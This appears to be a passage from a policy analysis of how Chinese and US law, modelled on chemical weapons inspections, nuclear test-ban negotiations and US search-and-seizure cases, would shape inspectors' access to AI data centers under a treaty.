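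China's current rules on controlled chemicals are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), in force since January 2019. Article 42 legally requires any company above the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds to accept inspection. The company must supply the data the inspection needs, answer the team's questions promptly and let it see the areas covered by its mandate. It must also help with sampling and provide a place to work. Companies have to keep production records for one to three years, depending on the chemical, so they can't easily claim that recent records no longer exist. The officials who handle the companies' declarations must protect the companies' commercial and technical secrets.

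These rules work because the company's own government instructs it to show particular things to a particular visitor. A manager who opens a production record for the OPCW is following a published Chinese rule and doesn't need to guess whether officials in Beijing would approve. The rules do not mention the State Secrets Law or cancel any part of it.

Local officials can also check whether companies are ready for an OPCW inspection. The Chongqing Economy and Information Technology Commission's *关于印发2025年度监控化学品“双随机、一公开”执法检查工作方案的通知* (2025), a plan for random checks on monitored chemicals, had officials draw two companies, 18 per cent of the city's total, and listed inspection preparations among the things they could examine.

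The rules are weaker on refusals. A company that turns inspectors away or obstructs them is ordered to correct its behaviour, warned and possibly fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,400). Makers of the more sensitive chemicals face a bigger threat because they need a licence, which they must renew every five years, and one condition is that they can carry out the treaty's obligations.

The rules also leave some doubt about undeclared sites. They define international inspection as OPCW visits to facilities connected with monitored chemicals, "including initial and routine inspections and so on", and don't name challenge inspections. A company outside the chemical industry that received a challenge inspection would have no such instructions. An undeclared data center would be in the same position if an AI regulation covered only declared ones.

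### Asking Alibaba Cloud for its job logs

Suppose China has joined an AI treaty but has not yet written domestic rules for it. Inspectors visit an Alibaba Cloud data center and ask for 90 days of job logs from a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Alibaba's staff would have to sort through the logs before they could answer. Most entries would concern ordinary business customers, whose affairs can't be state secrets, though they may be trade secrets. The staff could replace the engineers' names with numbers, which would largely satisfy the personal information law.

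Entries for a defence institute would be harder to show. The institute, or a body above it, would have classified the project, and Alibaba would have to give its own records of the work the same classification if they summarised or spelled out the secret content. Under the 2025 classification rules, other records of the work should not become secret. A line showing only that someone used 500 chips for six hours might therefore be safe to show, but a line naming the project might not be. The State Secrets Law also forbids processing secrets on systems that are not approved for them. If the staff found a secret project on an ordinary commercial cluster, the log would be evidence against Alibaba, giving the company another reason to withhold it.

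The complete log could be sensitive even if no single line was. Ninety days of records from a large cluster might reveal how much computing power China has and which industries use it. The 2025 rules address organisations that handle state secrets and combine data that becomes sensitive at a certain scale. If no official list covers the combined data, the organisation must protect it and report to the central body in charge of its industry. For a cloud company, that body would probably be the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which could classify the whole log.

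Alibaba would then need approval for the release. If the log contained a state secret, the body that classified the secret would have to agree. For anything else in the log, the Data Security Law doesn't specify which agencies are "the competent authorities". Alibaba might have to ask the industry ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the secrecy administration, and none of them would gain much by being the first to agree.

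The company would also know the possible penalty for each mistake. The first three rows below come from the Data Security Law and the last from the chemical rules.

| What the company does | Maximum fine for the company | Maximum fine for each person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives data to a foreign law enforcement body without approval | 5 million yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Sends important data abroad in breach of the rules | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
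| Refuses data to China's own police or security agencies | 500,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Refuses an OPCW inspection (chemical companies only) | 30,000 yuan | None listed |

In serious cases of either of the first two offences, regulators can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licence. Refusing the inspectors would carry no specific fine until China had written rules for the AI treaty. A sensible manager would therefore tell the inspectors that the request was with the authorities.

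An implementing regulation modelled on the chemical rules would change most of this. It could list job logs as records companies must show, set out which columns inspectors may read, and require companies to keep the logs for a year or more. The ministry would settle the classification questions before any inspector arrived, and refusing to show the logs would become the offence. But a ministry's rules rank below a statute, so the regulation could not override the secrecy law. The secrecy administration would need to confirm that the listed columns contained no state secrets, or the legislature would need to pass an exception to that law.

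Copying the chemical industry's penalties would be a mistake if Beijing wanted full cooperation. A company could be fined up to 5 million yuan for showing foreign law enforcement too much but only 30,000 for showing inspectors too little, so its managers would withhold anything they were unsure about. A higher fine for refusing would help, but it would probably help more to promise that nobody would be punished for showing inspectors a listed record in good faith. Whether a Chinese draft regulation included that promise would be a good early sign of how much Beijing wanted inspectors to see.

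## What US law lets the government require of a private company

While Alibaba's lawyers would worry about penalties for showing inspectors too much, an American developer's lawyers would start from a right to refuse inspection. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. The Supreme Court made clear in Reid v. Covert (1957) that treaties rank below the Constitution, so the government can't give up this right by signing one. Even if the United States joined an AI inspection treaty, a developer could turn inspectors away, and the government would usually need a judge's permission to send them in.

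In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may consider its constitutional limits on searches when deciding how much access to give, but it may not use those limits to hide a violation.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

Officials need a warrant to inspect commercial premises if the owner doesn't consent. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), when it reversed the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to let a fire department inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant.

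In September 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, where the president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him search the work area. The safety law did not mention warrants. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow and required a warrant, but made it easy to get. An inspector can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that the inspection meets "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", in the words of the Court's summary of the ruling. Lawyers call this an administrative warrant. Choosing a site at random from a list of declared data centers would probably meet that standard, because no official would have singled the company out.

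The government can sometimes inspect businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant, because their owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a 1982 inspection of Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where police without a warrant found stolen cars. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspections without warrants must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and what officials can search.

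The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court majority counted only four such industries in the previous 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. The case concerned a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to put the demand before a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. In *Opinion analysis*, Little wrote that the five-to-four ruling appeared to restrict the exception further.

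Under Patel, officials can still use an administrative subpoena, which is a simpler way to get records. An agency can issue one without going to a judge first, and the company can contest it in court before any penalty applies. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a 2002 count of about 335 such powers across the federal government. If Congress created such a power for AI, officials could demand a developer's job logs before visiting, but the visit would still need consent or a warrant.

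### Whether AI development is closely regulated

The best argument that AI belongs in the exception is that it is dangerous. The justices found that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". AI developers would have trouble saying the same of their own business, since several of them warn the public about what their models could do. Mining qualified partly because Congress considered it among the most hazardous industries, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Dewey*. AI's newness would not by itself rule it out, because the justices wrote in the same case that it would be absurd if an emerging industry with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections merely because its regulation was recent.

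But danger alone is not enough, because the rules must also be so extensive that an owner can't help knowing that inspectors will come. Burger needed a licence to run his junkyard, and New York law required him to record every vehicle and major part that came in or went out. No federal law regulates AI developers that heavily. Ordinary business rules don't count. In Patel, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to rely on the hotels' licences, taxes and sanitary standards, because almost any business would then qualify. On this point it cited a brief from Google, which would be one of the companies inspected under an AI treaty.

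A court today would therefore almost certainly find that AI development is not closely regulated. Congress could improve the government's chances by passing, alongside the treaty, a law that licensed large data centers, made them keep job logs and set a schedule of inspections.

Even then, the government would have to show that requiring a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection. It would argue that an operator can delete a log in seconds. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotel registers and lost, because the police could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing. In Burger, surprise was essential because stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly. A job log that a company must keep for a year is more like a hotel register. A cautious Congress would probably provide for warrants, as it did for chemical plants.

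### How the chemical weapons law handles a visit

U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) sets the American rules for OPCW inspections, which are the closest thing the United States has to a model for AI inspections. The section numbers below are the Act's own. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* contains the same provisions under different numbers. For example, section 305, on warrants, is § 6725.

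The US government must give the plant written notice within six hours of the OPCW announcing a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that (section 304). The notice includes the inspectors' names and the reason the OPCW picked the site. Officials must then ask for consent, which the person in charge may withhold "for any reason or no reason" (section 305).

Under the Act, the United States can agree on detailed inspection rules with the OPCW for a particular plant, but those rules can't limit the owner's right to refuse an inspection (section 302). Officials also can't make a company waive its constitutional rights in return for a federal contract or benefit (section 102), though they can write inspections into a contract to check that the company is performing it (section 308). If Congress copied these sections for AI, the government could not use its cloud contracts to obtain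 access for treaty inspectors.

If the plant refuses, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. Its sworn statement must show that the convention is in force, that the plant has to report its chemicals and is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed method. The statement must also give the purpose of the visit, the areas and documents to be searched, and the start and finish times. For most plants, the government must show that the plant has had no more than one routine inspection that year. For the less sensitive categories, it must also show that the visit won't take the national total above 20.

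If the statement covers all of this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The company isn't normally at the hearing. The judge mostly checks the statement against a list of requirements, and has little room to ask whether the inspection is a good idea.

A challenge inspection is much harder to arrange without consent. The government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that a search will find evidence of a crime. Another country's suspicion might not be enough, and that country might not want to show an American judge what its spies had found. An AI treaty would need challenge inspections mainly for undeclared data centers, where the evidence is likely to be secret.

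The Act makes it unlawful to refuse or delay an inspection that it authorises (section 306). It also allows an owner to withhold consent, so the ban presumably applies once there is a warrant. In the 1998 text, the civil penalty was up to $25,000 for each day of refusal, and a knowing violation could bring a year in prison (section 501). Both penalties are harsher than the small fine a Chinese chemical company risks. An American court can also order the plant to comply (section 502).

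### What the law keeps from inspectors

An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accompanies every OPCW team in the United States (section 303). Officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to join, which reassures managers that the visit won't lead to an unrelated fine. An AI law could exclude competition regulators for the same reason.

OPCW inspectors can look at anything on the premises that bears on compliance, but section 304 excludes several kinds of information, including financial, personnel and research data, unless the convention requires it. Inspectors can do most of their work at a chemical plant without this information. At an AI developer, research data could include the training records and safety tests that inspectors most wanted, and personnel data might include the names of the engineers who launched each training run. An AI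 treaty would have to list the records it required, or the same exclusion would leave inspectors with little beyond a count of chips.

Section 304 bars sending samples from an American plant to a laboratory abroad. The Senate insisted on this when it approved the convention in 1997. The nearest AI equivalent would be a saved copy of a model, or the files needed to re-run part of a training job. If these had to stay in the United States, inspectors would have to re-run that part on American machines, and Chinese officials might reasonably ask who had set up the machines.

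Section 404 exempts confidential business information from public records requests. An official who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. The section also applies to OPCW staff, although prosecuting an inspector who had gone home would be difficult. Congress added other penalties for that case. If the United States has to pay for a leak, it must sanction the responsible inspector for at least ten years, unless someone repays the money (section 103). It can also bar the inspector and his or her spouse and minor children from entering the country.

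### The national security exclusions

Under section 307, the president can refuse an inspection of any facility if he decides the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives states no such right, so a president who used section 307 could comply with US law while breaking the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, supporters of the treaty argued that blocking a challenge inspection violates one of the treaty's basic premises. They also thought the ban on exporting samples undermined confidence in the inspections, and the research service warned that other countries might copy both provisions.

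The US agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) addresses this problem more openly. The Additional Protocol gives the agency more information and wider access than basic nuclear safeguards do. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes activities "with direct national security significance" to the United States, and any locations or information associated with them, so the United States can use the exclusion without violating the agreement. The U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access* gives private companies the same right to refuse as the chemical law does, and lets the government then seek an administrative search warrant.

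An AI treaty would do better to follow the nuclear example, because other governments would at least know in advance what they could not inspect. But the exclusion would need much narrower wording. If a leading developer did any work for the armed forces, the government could argue that most of that developer's data centers were associated with national security.

### Whether an inspection takes the company's property

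The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The company could claim compensation if the government disclosed the data or let competitors use it, but only for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality.

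If the government promised by law to protect AI developers' secrets, it would therefore be liable if they leaked. Under the 1998 Act, the government is liable even when a foreign inspector is responsible for the leak. Section 103 requires a company that lost a secret to notify the government a year before suing, so that diplomats can seek redress. In court, the company only has to make a plausible initial case, which the government must then disprove. The value of a stolen training method would be hard to prove, but the claim could easily be for billions of dollars.

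A company could also object to the visit itself. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California regulation took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court reasoned that the regulation took away the farmers' right to keep people out. A developer might make the same argument against foreign inspectors.

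That argument would probably fail. The Court said that searches consistent with the Fourth Amendment don't take property, and that health and safety inspections generally don't either if they are a reasonable condition of a licence. An inspection under a valid warrant should meet the Fourth Amendment standard. Even if the developer won, a court would normally award it money and let the inspectors keep their access.

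### A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory

The US export rules could also hold up an inspection, because a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign national. The requirement depends on the person's country, usually the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, and not on their employer. If an international team included a Chinese citizen living in China and a Dutch citizen living in the Netherlands, the company might be free to show a file to the Dutch inspector but need a licence before showing it to the Chinese inspector.

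Much of an inspection would raise no problem under export rules. Looking at equipment counts as an export only if it reveals controlled technology or source code, so a Chinese inspector could probably count chips and read serial numbers. Showing the inspector design documents for an advanced chip would require a licence. Whether showing training software required one would depend on how the rules classified it. The treatment of finished models has already changed once. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

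A company that wilfully breaks the export rules risks a large fine, and its staff can face up to 20 years in prison. The penalty for refusing an inspection is much lighter. American managers would therefore have much the same reason as Alibaba's to withhold anything they were unsure about.

The government could solve this fairly easily by adding an exception for AI inspections to the export rules, which already contain one for OPCW inspections. Under the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the department can obtain and execute warrants for chemical inspections. It also issues export licences, so it could both get AI inspectors into the building and clear them to read the files.

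The president could instead keep Chinese inspectors off the team. Section 303 of the 1998 Act requires him to give great weight to any risk an inspector poses to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court can review his objection. Under a treaty between the United States and China alone, excluding Chinese inspectors would leave nobody to inspect on China's behalf.

### A developer refuses entry

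Suppose Congress has copied the 1998 Act for an AI treaty, with 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour limit on each visit. The inspectorate tells the US government at nine on a Monday morning that it will visit a developer's data center, and the company has written notice by three that afternoon.

On Tuesday, the company's lawyers reply that it does not consent. They don't have to explain why, and there is no penalty at this point. On Wednesday, Commerce Department officials take a sworn statement to a federal magistrate judge without inviting the company. If the site is above the treaty's threshold and the inspectorate chose it properly, the judge could sign the warrant the same day.

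Officials would show the company the warrant on Thursday, and most companies would then give in. The staff would spend Friday covering screens and deciding who should answer questions. The inspectors would arrive with an FBI agent at nine on Saturday and finish on Sunday morning, so the company's refusal would not have delayed them. With only 48 hours' notice, they would have arrived on Wednesday and might have had to wait a day for the warrant.

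If the company still refuses on Saturday, the fines begin. At the 1998 rate, 30 days of refusal would cost $750,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. The government would probably ask a district court to order the company to open the site, and the executives would take that order more seriously than the fines because a judge can jail people for contempt.

The company could also sue, claiming that the law is unconstitutional (section 503 of the 1998 Act allows this), and ask the court to stop the inspection until it rules. If the court agreed, the inspectors would probably leave and report that the site had denied them access. A judge could order the company to preserve its job logs in the meantime, so a later visit might still find them.

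The company might have a better chance with the president. It could tell the White House that the data center handled defence work and ask him to refuse the inspection on national security grounds. If he did so on Friday, the warrant would have no effect, and other governments would not know whether he was protecting the armed forces or the company.

### Whether these limits make American consent weaker than China's

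On paper, China's chemical rules look firmer because they give companies no right to demand a warrant. A Chinese negotiator could fairly question the value of American consent to inspections if every company could refuse them and the president could overrule the inspectorate.

Experience suggests that the right to refuse does little harm to routine inspections. The OPCW has inspected American chemical plants under these rules since 2000, and there is little record of any company fighting a warrant in court. The best-known case about the Act, Bond v. United States (2014), concerned a woman who spread chemicals on her rival's car, door and mailbox, rather than an inspection. Ballotpedia's *Marshall v. Barlow's* quotes the justices as "unconvinced" that requiring warrants would make inspections less effective. They expected the great majority of businesses to consent without one.

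AI developers might be less willing than chemical companies to accept inspection. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors can do their work without seeing research data. A developer whose most valuable secret was in its training records would have more reason to go to court, at least the first time. Once a court had upheld the law, refusing would do little more than delay an inspection by a few days.

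China's negotiator would have a better case against the president's veto. The veto's harmless record proves little, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, the kind a president would be most likely to block. If the United States wanted China to accept surprise visits to undeclared data centers, it would have to limit the veto in the treaty or expect China to claim a veto too.

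## China's resistance to inspection in nuclear arms control

In the talks that led to the 1996 nuclear test ban, China and the United States argued about surprise inspections, which China wanted to be rare and hard to demand. Since then, China has refused to negotiate any limit on its nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no limit to verify. This record is the best evidence that Beijing would refuse to let inspectors into AI facilities, but it doesn't show how companies would treat inspectors if Beijing let them in.

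### From the first test ban to the Yinhe

In January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, Chinese leaders decided to build nuclear weapons, according to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025), by Wu Riqiang, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They tried to get China to join, but China, which had not yet tested a weapon, refused. When China exploded its first bomb in 1964, its government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to protect the three countries' nuclear monopoly, according to *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025).

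The 1963 treaty involved no inspections. Washington and Moscow had left underground tests out of it partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and at that time Soviet officials described inspectors as spies more often than anyone else did. China objected to the treaty's purpose because it saw countries that had already tested many weapons making rules for a country that had not yet tested any. Wu thinks later proposals to limit testing strengthened this view.

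China had a more direct reason to distrust inspections after the summer of 1993. American officials claimed that the Yinhe, a container ship belonging to a state-owned Chinese company, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. American warships followed the Yinhe, which spent weeks at sea while the governments argued. Beijing eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials, advised by American experts, didn't find the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

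The inspection worked well, since it showed that American intelligence about the ship was wrong. But the United States paid nothing for the weeks of business that the Chinese side lost because of the mistake. A mistaken search of a data center could also be costly if it interrupted a training run, so China might reasonably ask for a rule on compensation.

### How many votes it takes to send inspectors

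From 1994 to 1996, negotiators in Geneva worked on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. An international network of seismic and other stations would monitor for them. If a country suspected an explosion, it could ask the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to send inspectors to the site. The treaty has no routine inspections, so inspectors would visit only after one country had accused another.

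For more than two years, China had opposed letting national technical means trigger an inspection. On 1 August 1996, its ambassador, Sha Zukang, offered what he called a major concession, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). Sha said "purely technical" means, such as seismic sensors, could play a supporting role, but reports from spies or informants could not, because China would never let a treaty legitimise espionage. He also complained that only a few advanced countries had national technical means, so they alone could choose whom to accuse.

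Sha had some reason to worry about spying. During the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as American newspapers reported in 1999.

The other dispute was over how many council votes an inspection would need. The United States originally wanted an inspection to go ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted against it, but reluctantly accepted a draft that required a simple majority in favour. China wanted two-thirds in favour, and Sha objected to inspectors "coming and going like international tourists". He then proposed 30 votes, roughly halfway between a simple majority and two-thirds.

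| Position | Votes needed on the 51-member council |
|---|---|
| Original US proposal | Inspection goes ahead unless 34 vote against |
| Chairman's draft, June 1996 | 26 in favour |
| China's compromise, August 1996 | 30 in favour |
| China's earlier position | 34 in favour |

Sha also suggested a sliding scale for the number of votes required. A request based only on data from the international monitoring network would need 26 votes, one that combined that data with national technical means would need 30, and one based on national technical means alone would need 34. Pakistan's ambassador proposed the same scale that day.

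The draft was changed to the number Sha had proposed, so the final treaty requires 30 votes in favour whatever the evidence. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. China got less of what it wanted on evidence, because the treaty lets a country rely on national technical means alone if its methods respect international law.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it is not in force, so no country can yet request an inspection. China had carried out a nuclear test on 29 July, three days before Sha's speech, and then announced that it would stop testing. Wu counts 45 Chinese tests and 1,050 American ones. He argues that the ban held Chinese warhead design at a low technical level.

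China therefore signed the test ban, which includes inspections, even though it would stay behind the United States. This supports the argument in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) that progress in arms control with China has not come from China catching up with American military capabilities.

China has also accepted another form of foreign monitoring by agreeing to host 11 of the treaty's monitoring stations and a laboratory, and it had finished all but one station by April 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The treaty organisation had certified six of the stations, though the first certifications came two decades after China signed. Beijing might similarly accept sealed power meters in a data center more readily than visits from foreign inspectors, but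 it probably wouldn't do so quickly.

### Refusing to negotiate, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the first Trump administration began pressing China to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in early 2021. China refused to join the talks. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the US envoy posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags. The next month, a senior Chinese diplomat replied that China would gladly join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Wu believes that shaming China this way only confirmed its view of arms control as a political tool.

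The Biden administration extended New START by five years and asked China only for talks on avoiding nuclear war. After a virtual summit in November 2021, the US national security adviser said that Biden and Xi had agreed to work towards such talks, according to Zhao (2024). Officials did not meet until November 2023, in Washington. In July 2024 China suspended the consultations, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

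The United States had also closed a channel of communication in 2019, when the Pentagon stopped supporting unofficial nuclear dialogues in which officers from China's missile force had taken part. Wu thinks the dialogues had helped these officers gain the expertise and confidence they would need in official talks.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, the US under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called for a new agreement that would also cover China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied the same day that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). China's foreign ministry repeated the refusal in its April treaty report, calling three-way talks "not fair, reasonable, or realistic".

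The two governments hardly mentioned inspectors in these exchanges. They never got as far as discussing verification because China refused to discuss limits, which left nothing to verify.

### Beijing's reasons

The fullest recent account of China's position is the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. It states that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make deep cuts in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner", and that other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It sets no numerical threshold for this, so China can decide for itself when the United States and Russia have cut enough.

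The government also argues that each country should decide how open to be, and that openness about intentions matters most. By that standard, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is already its main act of transparency. The United States usually asks for the numbers and locations of weapons instead. Inspectors can count missiles but can't confirm that a government will keep a promise about a future war.

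China has shown outsiders some weapons and sites, but only ones it chose itself. In September 2025, it paraded missiles from its land, sea and air forces together for the first time. In March 2026, it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 facility in Chongqing, a nuclear plant that it stopped building at 85 per cent complete and that inspectors with a free choice would probably not pick.

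A stronger argument for China keeping some things secret is that a small arsenal is easier to destroy. If an enemy knows where all of a country's missiles are and can destroy 90 per cent of them, a country with 100 missiles has ten left to retaliate with, while a country with 1,500 has 150. The smaller power therefore loses more by telling inspectors where its missiles are. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, suggests that less secrecy from China might even be a bad sign, because it could mean that China was moving away from a purely defensive posture.

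This argument has weakened as China has built more publicly visible missile sites. Wu reports that commercial satellite photographs show three fields with a total of 320 missile silos. Inspectors could still reveal which silos were empty, but the existence of the fields is already known.

China has also tried to limit how far others can design inspections in advance. In *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), a submission to the UN on disarmament verification, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported technical research but opposed any general template for future treaties, arguing that verification must belong to a specific treaty. Researchers who hope to agree on methods for inspecting data centers before governments agree on any limits could face the same objection.

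China supports verification in some areas of arms control. In the white paper, it backs a binding protocol with an "effective verification mechanism" for the treaty that bans biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft of such a protocol in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. China also supports a verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but negotiations have been stalled for decades, so its support has committed it to little. It already admits international inspectors to civilian chemical and nuclear plants.

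### The American charge of secret tests

Many officials in Washington doubt that weakness explains Chinese secrecy. DiNanno said in his February speech that China's entire arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls", according to the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He also accused China of secretly conducting nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said Chinese forces had used decoupling, which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

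According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said later that month that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He traced it to China's Lop Nur test site and called it "a probable explosion". Newsday reported his complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. Shen called the accusation completely unfounded and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

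The public evidence does not settle the question. The event was small, and comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes can show that an explosion is likely without proving it. According to Asia Times, two experts at the Arms Control Association called American claims of very small Russian and Chinese tests "unsubstantiated and highly debatable" in October 2025, before Washington released these details.

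If China did hide a nuclear test, its secrecy hid a broken commitment as well as protecting a small arsenal. If it didn't, the United States has falsely accused it on the basis of intelligence, as it did over the Yinhe. An inspection soon after the alleged test might have shown whether it took place, but the treaty that would have allowed one was not in force, partly because neither country had ratified it.

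### Chinese arguments for more openness

Some Chinese experts want their government to change its position. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a Chinese tradition of putting military strength ahead of reassuring other countries, and argues that a larger arsenal is straining that tradition. Other countries are reacting to the buildup, and some Americans want more warheads in response. Wu thinks China should learn to see reassurance as a shared interest, and that the United States could help by accepting that China can retaliate against it.

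*Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, an earlier study of the Cold War by Wu, found that regular talks and openness about military modernisation had helped Washington and Moscow avoid miscalculation. Wu proposed that Beijing learn from that experience. Jiang (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also called for China, Russia and the United States to hold bilateral dialogues on nuclear transparency.

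Even Sha, who argued hardest against easy inspections in 1996, later softened his position. After leaving the diplomatic service, he suggested that China could declare that it would "eventually accept nuclear verification", depending on how far the United States cut its arsenal, according to Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Such a declaration would fall far short of accepting an inspection, but Sha evidently did not think that China had to refuse inspections forever.

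### Whether the argument from weakness applies to AI

China trails the United States in advanced AI chips, partly because of American export controls. Its diplomats could therefore make much the same argument about AI as they do about nuclear weapons, that the leading country wants to set the rules while China still needs to catch up.

China would have a much weaker case for concealing AI data centers than for concealing missiles. A missile may not survive to deter anyone if an enemy can find it, but an Alibaba data center can train models just as well once the Americans know where it is. Large data centers are also hard to hide. China would have reason to protect detailed plans of their power and cooling systems, which could help a saboteur. It might also want to hide chips that companies had bought in breach of American export rules, since the serial numbers could help Washington find the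 sellers. The United States could promise not to use inspection records for that purpose, whereas no similar promise would make a missile safe once its location was known.

China's demand that the strongest countries cut first applies more easily to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American cluster has a million chips and the largest Chinese one has 200,000. If a treaty froze both at their current size, Beijing would probably see it as another attempt to lock in a lead. If the treaty instead limited every cluster to 300,000 chips, only the Americans would have to cut, and China would have a strong interest in sending inspectors to check that they had. It could hardly demand that without admitting inspectors itself. China's weaker position might therefore affect which limits it accepted more than whether it accepted inspection.

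The test ban suggests that Beijing can accept a freeze while it is behind, but may first want to finish work it considers essential. China carried out a last series of nuclear tests before accepting the ban in 1996, and it might similarly delay a freeze on AI until Chinese companies had enough chips of their own.

Sha's objection to spying would be harder to answer for AI than for nuclear tests, because an inspector at an AI developer might learn a valuable training method, whereas a suspected test site is mostly rock. His ban on human intelligence would also exclude some of the best evidence. If an engineer reported a secret training run, the inspectorate could not act until satellites or other sensors had confirmed the report, which might never happen.

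But Sha's case for a high voting threshold would not fit AI well. He argued that the test ban differed from the Chemical Weapons Convention because nuclear explosions "are not silent activities" and instruments could detect them from a distance. A training run produces no shock wave, and satellites can't show what a data center's chips are computing. By Sha's reasoning, an AI treaty should be closer to the chemical convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. His complaint about unequal technology is also out of date, since China now has a large fleet of observation satellites.

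China's insistence on voluntary transparency is the part of its position most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on China being weak. The white paper's section on military AI calls for humans to stay in control, an international framework and more training in ethics, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. A government could endorse all of these without admitting an inspector. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that the lack of verification commitments limits the practical effect of China's wider arms control agenda.

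If weakness were the main reason for China's refusals, China should become more willing to negotiate as it catches up. By the estimates Wu cites, its arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, yet it refused in 2026 as it had in 2019. This evidence isn't decisive, because the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. China could close the gap in AI chips sooner than the gap in warheads, but it would be unwise to design a treaty that depends on Beijing then welcoming inspectors.

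## International inspections China has accepted at civilian plants

China regularly admits international inspectors to civilian plants, though it refuses to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office, which says no other country has received as many. China has also offered 30 nuclear facilities for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2021, however, it refused to let the World Health Organization audit laboratories in Wuhan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, so a site's civilian status is evidently not Beijing's only consideration.

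### How many inspections, and of what

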